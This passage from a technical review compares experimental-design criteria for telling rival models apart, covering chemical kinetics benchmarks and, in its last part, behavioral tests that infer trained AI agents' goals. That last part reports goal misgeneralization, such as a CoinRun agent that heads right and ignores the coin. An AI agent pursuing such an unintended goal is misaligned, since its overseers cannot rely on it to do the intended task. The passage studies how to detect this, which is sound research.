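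The criterion that Michalik and coworkers published in 2010 uses Akaike weights, which divide a total of 1 among the models according to how well each fits, with a penalty for extra constants. For one response, Olofsson and colleagues write it as

score = Σ pᵢ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1 / Σⱼ exp[ −(ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ)²/(2sᵢ) + kᵢ − kⱼ ]

where kᵢ is the number of constants in model i. The weight wᵢ is what model i would receive if the measurement matched its prediction exactly. Two models with the same prediction and the same number of constants have to share that weight, so the paired experiment can't score above 0.5.

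Olofsson and colleagues proposed an alternative that stays closer to the exact information gain but has a closed form. It makes the same comparison between the mixture and the separate predictive distributions, but replaces the ordinary entropy with the quadratic Rényi entropy, which is −ln ∫ g(y)² dy for a density g. Here the logarithm comes after the integration, and the integral of a product of two normal densities has a simple formula. The result is the Jensen–Rényi criterion, which for one response is

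score = −ln( Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ zᵢⱼ ) − ½ Σᵢ pᵢ ln(4π sᵢ)

where zᵢⱼ is the same normal density as in the earlier lower bound on the information gain. Subtracting 0.15 from the score also gives a lower bound on the exact gain, so a high score guarantees some information.

Both newer criteria select B from the three experiments. The Akaike-weight scores are 0.88 for A, 0.98 for B and 0.51 for C, and the Jensen–Rényi scores are 0.38, 0.57 and 0.03. The Jensen–Rényi criterion undervalues differences in spread. If model 2's total variance at C were 125 instead of 25, the exact gain would rise, but the Jensen–Rényi score would fall from 0.03 to −0.09. An experiment for which both models predict the same distribution has a score of zero, so the criterion would rank that useless experiment above C, which is informative.

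The table gives scores for the paired and spread experiments when every prediction has a total variance of 1 and when every prediction has a total variance of 4. All the models have the same number of constants.

| Criterion | Paired, variance 1 | Spread, variance 1 | Paired, variance 4 | Spread, variance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box–Hill | 9.0 | 5.0 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| Akaike weights | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.495 | 0.498 |
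| Jensen–Rényi | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Exact gain (nats) | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.40 |

With a variance of 1, the spread experiment gives more information, and both newer criteria choose it. With a variance of 4, neighboring predictions in the spread experiment are only one standard deviation apart, and the paired experiment gives more information. The Jensen–Rényi criterion switches to the paired experiment, while the Akaike weights slightly favor the spread one. Olofsson and colleagues found the same pattern when they plotted the criteria for four models over a range of settings. As uncertainty grew, the Jensen–Rényi criterion moved toward the lumped settings before the Akaike-weight criterion did.

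Lumping is therefore not always a mistake, which supports Buzzi-Ferraris's defense of a clean split between groups. His case is stronger when the investigator can plan more than one run. Suppose the total variance is 1, all of it noise, and a third experiment pairs the models differently, with predictions of 0, 6, 0 and 6. Running this and the original paired experiment once each identifies the right model 99.7% of the time, compared with 88% for running the spread experiment twice. A criterion that evaluates only one run at a time would start with the spread experiment, because it doesn't account for what the next run will add.

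If no experiment can separate the models within a pair, the investigator can get no further than separating the pairs. Whether that is enough depends on the purpose. For example, two models that agree at every setting a reactor will use are equally good for running it.

### Estimating the exact gain

With enough computing time, an investigator can avoid these substitutes and estimate the exact gain by simulation:

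1. Draw a model according to the current probabilities, and draw values for its constants.
2. Simulate a result from that model at the proposed setting.
3. Divide the density that the model's predictive distribution gives the result by the density under the mixture of all the models, and take the logarithm.
4. Repeat many times and average the logarithms.

A thousand simulated results would estimate experiment B's gain of 0.50 nats with a standard error of 0.016, which is more than precise enough to rank B above A. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) notes that such an estimate is unbiased when the list of models is finite and their predictive densities are exact. The computation needed for each candidate experiment then grows with the number of simulated results times the number of models.

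The densities can rarely be calculated exactly, because a model's density for a result is an average over the possible values of its constants. When they can't, the investigator needs a second simulation inside the first to estimate them. *Intelligent data collection for network discrimination in material flow analysis* (2025) derives three such nested estimators for choosing between possible networks of material flows. The first draws the models at random, as in the steps above. The second goes through every model in turn, which removes the chance variation in how often each comes up. The third simulates results from the mixture and averages the divergence between the models' probabilities before and after each result.

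*Model Discovery Agent* also uses a quick-to-compute upper bound, which treats the mixture as a single normal distribution with the same variance. When every model has total variance s and the predicted means have variance b, the bound is ½ ln(1 + b/s). It gives 0.35 nats for A and 0.55 for B, close to the exact 0.34 and 0.50 and far tighter than the Box–Hill bound. But the only property of the predicted means it uses is their variance, which is 9 in the paired experiment and 5 in the spread one. Maximizing it therefore selects the paired experiment at every noise level, as the Box–Hill criterion does.

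### Models without derivatives

Simulation can be too slow for large models, and the classical criteria need derivatives that many industrial programs don't supply.

Olofsson and colleagues fill this gap with Gaussian-process surrogates. A Gaussian process interpolates between known points and gives an estimate and an uncertainty at every point. The investigator runs the original program at a range of settings and values of the constants, then fits a Gaussian process to the outputs. The fitted surface has derivatives, so the investigator can calculate the prediction variance with the usual formula and add the surrogate's own uncertainty. Any of the criteria can then use the result. Choosing the experiments this way took minutes on the problem where one sampling method had taken six days.

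Surrogates that used the same linear approximation as the original formulas performed much like them. A version that also used second derivatives gave inconsistent results. With the Box–Hill criterion and posterior rule, this version raised the success rate from 81% to 96% on one problem but lowered it from 75% to 16% on another.

### The ammonia benchmark

Olofsson and colleagues simulated, among other problems, one from a 1990 paper by Buzzi-Ferraris and coworkers. The problem has four rate laws for making ammonia from hydrogen and nitrogen, and the investigator controls the temperature, the pressure and the proportion of ammonia in the feed. Each simulation began with five runs at random settings and allowed up to 40 more. Olofsson and colleagues used 100 sets of initial data, all generated from the same law.

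The simulations used three decision rules. The posterior rule accepts a model when its probability reaches 0.999. The chi-squared rule discards models that fail an adequacy test at the 1% level, until only one remains. The Akaike rule accepts a model when its Akaike weight reaches 0.999. The last column of the table counts additional runs only in the simulations that found the right model.

| Decision rule | Design | Right model | Wrong model | Undecided | Mean additional runs |
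|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | Box–Hill | 81% | 0% | 19% | 20.9 |
| Posterior | Jensen–Rényi | 87% | 0% | 13% | 22.2 |
| Posterior | Random | 2% | 0% | 98% | 34.5 |
| Chi-squared | Buzzi-Ferraris | 81% | 1% | 18% | 20.6 |
| Chi-squared | Jensen–Rényi | 84% | 1% | 15% | 21.1 |
| Chi-squared | Random | 10% | 1% | 89% | 14.5 |
| Akaike | Akaike weights | 100% | 0% | 0% | 7.1 |
| Akaike | Jensen–Rényi | 100% | 0% | 0% | 6.6 |
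| Akaike | Random | 73% | 2% | 25% | 21.3 |

Designed experiments did far better than random ones under the posterior and chi-squared rules. Under the Akaike rule, random designs often succeeded too, but they needed about three times as many runs. The differences between the design criteria are small. Jensen–Rényi beat Box–Hill by six percentage points, which is little more than one standard error with 100 simulations each, and Jensen–Rényi used slightly more runs.

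As originally proposed, the Akaike-weight procedure succeeded every time with a third of the runs Box–Hill used. Much of this advantage appears to come from the Akaike rule rather than from better experiments. Jensen–Rényi designs did just as well under that rule, and random designs went from 2% to 73% success when only the rule changed. The Akaike rule favors models with few constants, and the law that generated the data had two, while two of its rivals had four and six. The rule might do worse if one of those two rivals were the true law.

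The mean number of runs can also be misleading. Under the chi-squared rule, random designs needed an average of 14.5 additional runs, fewer than Buzzi-Ferraris designs, because they succeeded only in the 10% of simulations that happened to be easy.

A third problem tested the same pairs of criteria on five models of a reaction in a mixed fluid, with up to 100 additional runs when the hardest model to identify was true. Jensen–Rényi succeeded in 72% of simulations, compared with 75% for Box–Hill, and in 97%, compared with 98% for Akaike weights. It clearly led only Buzzi-Ferraris, by 49% to 34%, but with the second-derivative surrogates Jensen–Rényi succeeded in 7% and Buzzi-Ferraris in 33%.

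### When fast decisions are wrong

Another test problem, from the 1984 paper by Buzzi-Ferraris and coworkers, has two measured responses and four kinetic models with four constants each. Olofsson and colleagues used 500 sets of five initial runs on it, again with up to 40 more runs.

| Decision rule | Design | Right model | Wrong model | Undecided | Mean additional runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
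| Posterior | Box–Hill | 86.4% | 13.6% | 0% | 2.6 |
| Posterior | Random | 59.0% | 40.6% | 0.4% | 3.4 |
| Chi-squared | Buzzi-Ferraris | 64.2% | 5.0% | 30.8% | 2.9 |
| Chi-squared | Random | 85.8% | 4.4% | 9.8% | 10.4 |
| Akaike | Akaike weights | 62.4% | 37.6% | 0% | 2.1 |

Under the posterior rule, Box–Hill designs were clearly better than random ones. They still led to the wrong model in 13.6% of simulations, even though the rule accepted a model only when its posterior probability reached 0.999. If that probability were reliable, the error rate would have been about 0.1%.

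The likely cause is that the linear approximation made the predictions look too precise after so few runs. When Olofsson and colleagues replaced the models with surrogates, which add some uncertainty, the error rate with Box–Hill designs fell to 4.4% and the mean number of additional runs rose from 2.6 to 4.3. They similarly suggest that model selection was more conservative with surrogates because the predicted variance was larger.

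The Buzzi-Ferraris procedure chose the wrong model less often than Box–Hill but left nearly a third of the simulations undecided. Which procedure is better depends on how serious a mistake would be. Olofsson and colleagues prefer an undecided result, because an inaccurate drug model that passes early testing can become very expensive later.

These results don't show which of the two criteria chose better experiments, because the decision rule also changed. Under the same chi-squared rule, random designs found the right model more often than Buzzi-Ferraris designs did, but needed more than three times as many runs. Olofsson and colleagues don't explain this. The procedure's stopping threshold may have ended some searches early, while random designs continued because they have no score to compare with the threshold. Or the designed runs may have led the test to reject all four models, which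 also counts as undecided.

### Comparisons that hold the rule fixed

The ammonia table allows a fair comparison within each decision rule, and the kinetic table allows a fair comparison between a criterion and random choice. Some other studies also kept the decision rule the same. Meeter and colleagues applied the same likelihood ratios to Box–Hill and Chernoff's procedure, and Donckels and colleagues used one chi-squared test with all four of their criteria. Yousefi and colleagues compared designs by how often the correct model had the higher likelihood.

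*A design criterion for symmetric model discrimination based on nominal confidence sets* derives its criterion from the decision rule, which selects whichever of two models fits the data more closely. For a given set of n runs, each model's possible predictions form a surface in n-dimensional space, and the measurements are a point near the true model's surface. If noise moves that point by less than half the shortest distance between the two surfaces, the true model is sure to fit at least as well as its rival. The criterion is therefore to choose the runs that maximize this distance, using linear approximations and a plausible range for each constant.

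Even when the rule is fixed, a comparison favors a criterion if the researcher judges it by the quantity it was built to improve. *LLM-IDEA* (2026), for example, compares seven ways of choosing experiments for an automated system that builds mechanistic models, including information gain, disagreement between predictions and random choice. A-optimal design, which minimizes the average variance of the estimated constants, did best, beating the system's own method on 64 tasks and losing on 14. But the measure of success was the error in the constants, which A-optimal design is meant to reduce, as the paper notes. The result doesn't show which method would most often identify the right model.

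### Two models that no method could separate

In their hardest problem, Olofsson and colleagues simulated a biochemical network with nine components. The investigator could measure two of them, starting with 20 runs and adding up to 100. Each of the four rival models had ten constants, and model 1 generated the data. The researchers then repeated the exercise without model 2.

| Design and rule | Right, four models | Wrong, four models | Undecided, four models | Right, without model 2 |
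|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box–Hill, posterior | 15.9% | 7.9% | 76.2% | 89.5% |
| Buzzi-Ferraris, chi-squared | 9.5% | 0% | 90.5% | 77.2% |
| Akaike weights, Akaike rule | 33.3% | 7.9% | 58.7% | 95.6% |

Models 1 and 2 differ only in which reaction one of the components slows down. In each model, the rate of that reaction is divided by a constant plus the component's concentration. Olofsson and colleagues explain that if the concentration is small compared with the constant, the divisor hardly changes, so fitting can absorb it into the rate constant and the two models become nearly identical. The difference between their predictions was often smaller than the measurement noise.

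Removing model 2 showed why the methods had failed, but a real investigator wouldn't know which of the two models to remove. The investigator could report that the data support this pair over the other two models, the kind of result Buzzi-Ferraris defended, but the benchmark counts that as undecided. The posterior rule suits this situation less well, because it keeps dividing probability between the two models and can reach its threshold by chance. When it named a model here, it was wrong a third of the time.

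Olofsson and colleagues suggest separating the pair by reducing the noise, measuring more of the components or adding new conditions to vary. Another option is to use the physical meaning of the constants to narrow their allowed ranges, which limits how closely each model can match the other's predictions.

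## How did the criteria perform on real reactions?

Researchers know which model generated the data in a simulation, but not in a laboratory. A study of a real reaction can therefore show that a criterion led to a decision, but showing that the decision was right requires separate evidence.

### New experiments and replays

Hunter and Mezaki (1967), in *An experimental design strategy for distinguishing among rival mechanistic models*, applied the Box–Hill procedure to two models of the catalytic hydrogenation of propylene. With only two models, this tested the divergence part of the criterion but not the weights. The abstract doesn't specify how many runs there were, which model won, or whether Hunter and Mezaki ran new experiments.

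Three years later, Froment and Mezaki replayed a sequential discrimination procedure by Box and coworkers on existing data. *Sequential discrimination and estimation procedures for rate modeling in heterogeneous catalysis* (1970) uses Hosten and Froment's measurements of the isomerization of n-pentane, which turns the straight-chain molecule into a branched one. A replay requires no new experiments, but the procedure can choose only settings that someone has already measured. If the most informative setting isn't among them, the replay can't show what a run there would have achieved. The abstract doesn't report which model the procedure favored.

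In 1989, a team that included Bacon and Downie used a sequential strategy to direct new experiments on the oxidation of propylene over bismuth molybdate. One of the team's two criteria for designing runs was a joint criterion with two aims, presumably discrimination and estimation, as in the compromise by Hill, Hunter and Wichern described earlier. Schwaab and colleagues report that pursuing both aims at once is discouraged in the literature. In practice, a joint criterion selects some runs for discrimination and others for estimation, and some of the estimation runs estimate the constants of models that turn out to be wrong. Froment and Mezaki illustrated a procedure for discrimination and then a separate one for estimation.

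These applications show that investigators could use the procedures on real catalysts, but not that the procedures saved any runs. Measuring a saving would require studying the same reaction again with experiments chosen another way. A replay makes that comparison easy, because the investigator can also draw runs at random from the same data and count how many it takes to reach the same conclusion.

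### Which measurement carries the error

Froment and Mezaki also compared two ways of estimating the constants. In a flow reactor, the investigator sets the space time (the amount of catalyst divided by the feed rate) and measures the conversion (the fraction of the feed that reacts). One method minimizes the squared errors in conversion, which requires nonlinear regression. The other minimizes the squared errors in space time, which is easier because it requires only linear regression, but it treats the quantity the investigator sets as if it were the one measured with error.

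For example, suppose a reversible reaction approaches an equilibrium conversion of 0.60 at a rate proportional to the remaining distance, with a rate constant of 1 per hour. Each measured conversion has a standard deviation of 0.01. At a conversion of 0.30, an error of that size corresponds to about 2 minutes of space time. At 0.57, where the conversion has almost stopped rising, it corresponds to about 20 minutes. The noise variance is constant in terms of conversion, but in terms of space time it is a hundred times larger at 0.57 than at 0.30.

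The choice also affects the design of experiments. Suppose two models predict conversions that differ by 0.005 at each of these settings. The settings are equally good for telling the models apart, since the gap is half a standard deviation of the noise at both. But the gap expressed as space time is about 1 minute at the first setting and 10 minutes at the second. Hunter and Reiner's rule would then score the second setting a hundred times as high as the first, unless the investigator also corrected for the unequal noise.

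### How well the noise is known

In a laboratory, investigators have to estimate the noise variance, which they would set themselves in a simulation, and the estimate has a large effect on the posterior probabilities. Suppose two models have equal prior probabilities and the same number of constants, equally well determined, and that their sums of squared residuals after fitting are 2.0 and 2.6. The odds in favor of the first model are then exp(0.6/(2σ²)), where σ² is the noise variance.

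| Assumed noise variance σ² | Odds for the first model | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 403 to 1 | 0.998 |
| 0.1 | 20 to 1 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 4.5 to 1 | 0.82 |

Halving the assumed variance squares the odds between the models. So with the same measurements, an investigator who assumed a small variance would accept the first model with great confidence, while one who assumed a larger variance would run more experiments.

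Henson and colleagues derived separate formulas for full, partial and minimal information about the variance, so an investigator who doesn't know it doesn't have to assume a value. In the example, suppose the data leave 20 degrees of freedom and the investigator averages over all possible variances, giving equal prior weight to each order of magnitude. The odds are then about 14 to 1, which is a posterior probability of 0.93.

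Repeated runs improve the estimate, but they may not reveal every fault in the assumptions. Schwaab and colleagues point out that the usual tests also assume normal and independent errors, which investigators can rarely check without many repeated runs. If a catalyst slowly loses activity, for example, runs made close together share an error. Three repeats in one afternoon could then agree closely but all differ from a repeat the following week.

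### Runs at the edge of the range

Design criteria often select settings at the limits of what the investigator allows. In the simulated water–gas shift study with five rate laws, Schwaab and colleagues kept the pressures of the four gases at 0.25 or 0.50 atm in the preliminary runs, but allowed anything from 0.05 to 1.00 atm in the designed runs. Of the 18 runs they designed with their two criteria, 17 had at least one pressure at a limit. About a third of settings picked at random from the same grid would have had one.

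This makes sense because models that agree on the existing data usually diverge as the conditions move away from it. But real equipment and catalysts may also behave differently at the limits, in ways that none of the rival models describes.

The surface reaction from the earlier sections shows what can go wrong. Suppose Eley–Rideal is correct and the investigator has made eight runs at each of the three low pressures. During the run at 50 kPa, carbon deposits block nearly 40% of the catalyst's sites. The Eley–Rideal rate is proportional to the number of sites, so the investigator measures a rate of about 28 instead of 45.5.

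After refitting, the damaged catalyst's result adds about 88 to the weighted sum of squares for Eley–Rideal, the right law, but only about 13 for Langmuir–Hinshelwood, whose parameters can be adjusted to fit that result more closely. Noise adds another 23 on average, and the adequacy test rejects a law when the total exceeds 35. The investigator will therefore almost certainly reject Eley–Rideal, while Langmuir–Hinshelwood will pass about half the time.

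A second run at 1 kPa would reveal the problem. With the deposits still in place, the rate would be about 5.1, down from 8.3 by ten standard deviations of the noise. Neither law can explain two such different rates at the same setting. No criterion for telling the two laws apart would select this run, because they predict almost the same rate at 1 kPa. The investigator has to plan such checks separately, and they are most useful just after a run under extreme conditions.

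Preliminary runs also help by limiting how closely a wrong model can be refitted to a new result. *Model-based design of experiments for temporal analysis of products* describes a case in which the models could be refitted too easily. The reactor in the study sends pulses of gas over a catalyst, and researchers can vary the strength of the pulses, the delay between them and the temperature. The researchers, apparently working in simulation, found an experiment that maximized the divergence between three proposed mechanisms. The experiment improved discrimination at first, but once they had refitted the kinetic constants, they could no longer tell the mechanisms apart.

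### When several models remain

Laboratory data often leave more than one model plausible. In the hydrogenation study by Stewart and colleagues, the leading model had a posterior probability of only 0.605. The entropy across all eighteen models was about 1.0 nats, compared with 2.9 if they had been equally probable. The data had therefore ruled out most of the models without clearly identifying the best one. To raise the leading model's probability to 0.95, a further result would have to be about 12 times as probable under that model as under its rivals taken together.

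If Stewart and colleagues had then used Box–Hill to design experiments, the product of the two models' probabilities would have been 0.129 for the first and second models, 0.101 for the first and third, and 0.036 for the second and third. The next run would probably have tested the leading model against one or both of its closest rivals.

A model that clearly beats its rivals is still only the best of those considered, and the settings the investigator considered may not include the experiments that would count against it. In the removal of nitrogen oxide, for example, the evidence against the Eley–Rideal mechanism came from doubling the number of surface sites. A criterion applied only to temperature, pressure and feed could not have selected that experiment.

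## How can the criteria score a behavioral test between candidate goals?

Several goals may explain a trained AI agent's past behavior equally well, just as two rate laws fitted the low-pressure data. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a neural network so that it earns more of a numerical reward. The agent earned a reward only for reaching a coin, which lay at the far right of every training level, next to a wall. "Get the coin" and "go right" therefore called for the same actions throughout training.

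When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and went to the right-hand end. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one that earned the reward. The two candidate goals are the rival models, and each level is a possible experiment. Levels with a moved coin could separate the two goals, unlike the training levels.

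### Which outcome to record

How much a behavioral test reveals depends on which outcome the experimenter records. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, reports that an agent trained in the usual way took the coin in 59.13% of the levels where its position was random. This is weak evidence that the agent was pursuing the coin, because a baseline agent took it in 55.50% of levels. The study suggests that the trained agent did slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. When it missed a coin, it kept moving to the right.

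Suppose an agent that only wants to go right takes the coin in 55.5% of levels, and one that wants the coin takes it in 95%. If the two goals are equally probable, recording whether the agent took the coin has an expected information gain of 0.12 nats per level. If the experimenter puts the coin on a side branch, where an agent heading right would pick it up only 5% of the time, the gain roughly quadruples, to 0.49 nats.

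Langosco and colleagues also tested a third candidate goal. In training, the coin always lay beside the end wall, so the agent might have learned to go to the wall rather than to go right. To distinguish these goals, they made the wall permeable. An agent whose goal was to reach the wall should stop there or come back to it, while one whose goal was to go right should pass through. The agent passed through all 114 times that it reached the wall. Even if an agent with the wall as its goal passed through by mistake half the time, the probability of 114 passes in a row would be about 5 × 10⁻³⁵.

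### Turning a goal into a rival model

To serve as a rival model, a candidate goal must assign a probability to each outcome of each test. A goal such as "get the coin" doesn't specify these probabilities the way a rate law specifies a number for every setting, so deriving them requires assumptions about how skilled the agent is and how often it acts at random.

A common assumption is the Boltzmann rule, under which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the total reward the agent can expect after taking that action and β measures how consistently it prefers better actions. The agent acts at random when β = 0 and almost always takes the best action when β is very large.

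Suppose the agent comes to a fork, with the coin down one branch and the end of the level down the other. The coin branch is worth 1 more than the other branch under the coin goal and 1 less under the go-right goal. The table shows how β affects the test when the goals are equally probable.

| β | Takes coin branch, coin goal | Takes coin branch, go-right goal | Expected gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
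| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

β plays the same role here as the noise variance does for a rate law. An experimenter who overestimates β will expect each test to be more informative than it is and will draw conclusions that are too confident.

Another approach is to train agents known to have each goal and count how often each outcome occurs. Langosco and colleagues point out that calculating the probability of an agent's whole path this way is intractable, but a simple outcome, such as whether the agent takes the coin, needs only a count. Agents known to seek the coin are easy to train. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level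 later collected them wherever they appeared. Both studies varied the coin's position to find out when misgeneralization occurs, but a tester could also use their agents to estimate how often a coin-seeking agent of similar skill misses the coin.

The assumed error rate can determine whether a candidate goal passes an adequacy test. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which suggests that it was following color rather than shape. A color goal with an assumed error rate of 10% fits that result well, but the same goal with an error rate of 3% fails the test.

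For an agent built on a language model, the candidate goals may start as sentences. In an experiment from *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), the language model GPT-4o wrote 20 hypotheses about an agent's restaurant preferences. The agent moved between rooms and could eat at any restaurant it found. The method gave the hypotheses equal starting probabilities, then updated them by comparing the agent's moves with what each hypothesis implied.

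Tests of such agents also need a base rate for comparison. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent had to reach a target in a small grid that also contained a useless key. It picked up the key in 17% of trials. When one of two paths contained a key, it did so 67.3% of the time. The paper's tentative explanation is an association between keys and progress in games. If the paths were otherwise equal, an agent with no interest in keys would take the path with the key about half the time, so only the excess over 50% needs explaining.

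### Two tests scored

Take two equally probable goals for the CoinRun agent, getting the coin and going right, and two possible tests.

- **Test 1** records whether the agent takes a coin placed at a fork. The probability is 0.8 under the coin goal and 0.2 under the go-right goal.
- **Test 2** records whether the agent turns around and goes back for a coin it has passed. The probability is 0.2 under the coin goal and one in a million under the go-right goal.

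The exact gain is easy to calculate when a test has only two outcomes. In test 1, the agent is equally likely to take the coin or leave it. Either result raises the probability of one goal to 0.8, which leaves an entropy of 0.50 nats. The gain is 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19 nats.

In test 2, the agent turns back with an average probability of 0.1. If it does, the coin goal is almost certain and practically no entropy remains. If it doesn't, which happens 90% of the time, the coin goal's probability falls only from 0.50 to 0.44, and the entropy is still 0.687 nats. The average remaining entropy is 0.9 × 0.687 = 0.62 nats, so the gain is 0.07 nats.

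The Box–Hill score needs only the two divergences, computed with sums over the outcomes instead of integrals. The table also gives the chance, averaged over the two goals, that the wrong goal is more probable after one run and after nine runs.

| Test | Box–Hill score | Exact gain (nats) | Wrong goal ahead, one run | Wrong goal ahead, nine runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 20% | 2% |
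| 2 | 0.62 | 0.07 | 40% | 7% |

The Box–Hill criterion selects test 2, the worse test by every other measure in the table. As with experiment C, most of the score comes from a result that is almost impossible under one of the models. Here that result would multiply the odds by 200,000.

The Box–Hill score also depends heavily on how often an agent with the go-right goal would turn back. An experimenter could not check by observation whether this happens once in a million levels or once in a thousand. If the figure were one in a thousand instead of one in a million, the Box–Hill score of test 2 would fall from 0.62 to 0.27, and the criterion would select test 1 instead. The exact gain would fall only from 0.075 to 0.072. If the experimenter assumed that an agent with the go-right goal would never turn back, the Box–Hill score would be infinite.

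When a test has a few discrete outcomes, an experimenter can calculate the gain exactly. With five goals and four outcomes, the sum has only twenty terms and doesn't involve the integral that led Box and Hill to use the bound. The sum becomes too large to compute only when the outcome is the agent's whole path. Twenty moves with four choices each allow about 10¹² paths, so the experimenter has to estimate the gain from simulated paths.

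Rare outcomes don't inflate the Buzzi-Ferraris–Forzatti score, and it ranks the tests correctly. In test 1 the gap is 0.6 and each variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the score is 0.36/0.32, or 1.1. In test 2 it is 0.04/0.16, or 0.25. But the score can also be misleading, because it relies on the outcome being a number. If the agent could go to one of four rooms, numbering the rooms differently would change the score but not the exact gain.

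### A million to one for a goal that doesn't fit

Suppose the experimenter runs 40 independent trials of test 1, and the agent takes the coin in 25 of them. Each coin taken multiplies the odds in favor of the coin goal by 4, and each coin left divides them by 4. The final odds are 4²⁵/4¹⁵ = 4¹⁰, or about a million to one.

Yet an agent with the coin goal should have taken about 32 coins and left 8. The chi-squared statistic is

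(25 − 32)²/32 + (15 − 8)²/8 = 7.7

with one degree of freedom. The limit at the 1% level is 6.6, so an adequacy test rejects the coin goal. It rejects the go-right goal far more decisively, with a statistic of 45. The posterior probability of 0.999999 shows only that the coin goal fits better than a very bad rival.

The *CoinRun* study suggests a third model that might be missing from the list. An agent that goes right and takes any coins on its route might collect 55.5% of the coins, as the baseline agent did. It would then take about 22 of the 40, close to the 25 observed, and the chi-squared statistic would be only 0.8. This model is 17 times as likely as the coin goal. If all three models had started with equal probabilities, the coin goal would have ended at 0.05. The million-to-one odds came from the experimenter's mistaken assumption that an agent heading right would take the coin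 only 20% of the time.

Langosco and colleagues build a similar check into their definition of goal misgeneralization. They compare the candidate goals with *devices*, fixed patterns of behavior that pursue no goal. In a small grid, the candidate goals were to reach each of the accessible squares. One agent reliably walked to where the target had been in training, although the target had moved, and the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was pursuing a goal. Another agent had memorized a route and moved at random when it started elsewhere, and its probability was 0.07. With devices in the comparison, a clumsy agent doesn't have to be assigned whichever goal fits least badly. An adequacy test is still needed, because the agent may be pursuing a goal that nobody has listed. Langosco and colleagues also say that useful prior probabilities over goals are hard to define, and that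 the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

### Refitting, eliminating and stopping

Investigators refit every rate law before comparing them, and they need to refit candidate goals too. In the forty runs above, the calculation for both goals used β = 1.39. If the experimenter instead fits β separately for each goal, the coin goal fits best at β = 0.51, which predicts that the agent takes 62.5% of the coins. The go-right goal fits best at β = 0, which predicts that the agent acts at random and takes half of them. The odds in favor of the coin goal then fall to 3.5 to 1, from a million to 1, so nearly all of the apparent evidence came from the assumption about the agent's skill. With β refitted, both goals pass the adequacy test.

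The experimenter can estimate β from the training levels. Both goals call for the same actions there, so these levels don't show which goal is right, but they do show how reliably the agent carries out a goal. Similarly, the low-pressure runs hardly separated the two rate laws but constrained their constants. If several thousand training levels showed that β was close to 1.39, the forty test runs would again be evidence against both goals. This assumes that the agent is as skillful in the test levels as in training, which the experimenter should check separately.

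Uncertainty about skill affects a yes-or-no outcome differently from a measured rate. Suppose the probability of taking the coin under the coin goal could be anything from 0.6 to 1, with an average of 0.8. The prediction for one run is the same as if the probability were known to be 0.8, so the expected gain is also the same. The uncertainty matters when the experimenter repeats the test, because every run shares the same unknown probability. The experimenter has to average the likelihood of the whole series over the possible values, because multiplying the single-run probabilities together would overstate the evidence.

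Buzzi-Ferraris and Forzatti's practice of judging each model separately applies directly to candidate goals. Donckels and colleagues' advice to retest discarded models also applies, since a goal that failed may pass once the agent's skill is better estimated.

Their stopping rule also applies here, but the exact gain gives a more meaningful threshold than a score of 1. Running a test n times independently yields at most n times the expected gain of one run. Suppose two goals are equally probable and the best available test has an expected gain of 0.001 nats. Reducing the average entropy to 0.20 nats, its value when one goal has a probability of 0.95, would take at least about 500 runs. An experimenter who can do only 100 runs should stop and look for a different kind of test, or report that the goals remain unresolved. For some pairs of goals, every possible test has an expected gain of zero.

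### Choosing environments to identify a reward

Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers an agent's reward function from its behavior, have developed methods for choosing tests. A reward function, which assigns a number to each state the agent can reach, is one precise way to state a goal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) considers an experimenter who can observe the same agent in several environments.

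Amin and Singh give the example of an agent that always walks to square x by the shortest route. It may value only x, or it may also value square y a little. If walls are added so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and the agent goes to y, it must value y. Amin and Singh call this kind of ambiguity *experimental unidentifiability*, because a further experiment can remove it. No experiment can show whether every reward has been doubled, because doubling them never changes an optimal agent's behavior.

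An experimenter with complete control over the environment needs few experiments to learn how much an agent values each state. In Amin and Singh's procedure, the experimenter first makes the agent choose between pairs of states, many pairs at once, and finds the best and worst states by elimination. The experimenter then offers a choice between staying in each remaining state and taking a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds to find where each state's value lies between those two. For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, this takes about 21 environments.

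Experimenters have a limited choice of environments in practice, so Amin and Singh also propose a greedy rule. For each available environment, the rule finds the smallest volume of reward functions that the result could eliminate, across all possible true reward functions. It then selects the environment where this minimum is largest. Alberton and colleagues apply the same logic when they count the rate laws that an experiment would eliminate in the worst case.

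Amin and Singh tested the greedy rule in simulated 10 × 10 mazes, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The rule chose each maze from ten random ones. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any square's estimated reward averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two random methods. The greedy rule needed only 16 mazes to match the random method's result. The lowest error from any single maze was above 5. These figures assume that the experimenter sees what the agent would do in every square and that the agent always acts optimally, so a single mistake by the agent could permanently eliminate the true reward function.

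If the agent's randomness follows a known rule, observing it in just two environments may be enough to identify its reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that behavior in sufficiently different environments then determines the reward up to a constant. The proof assumes perfect knowledge of the behavior, so it doesn't show how many runs an experiment needs.

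### Information gain in practice

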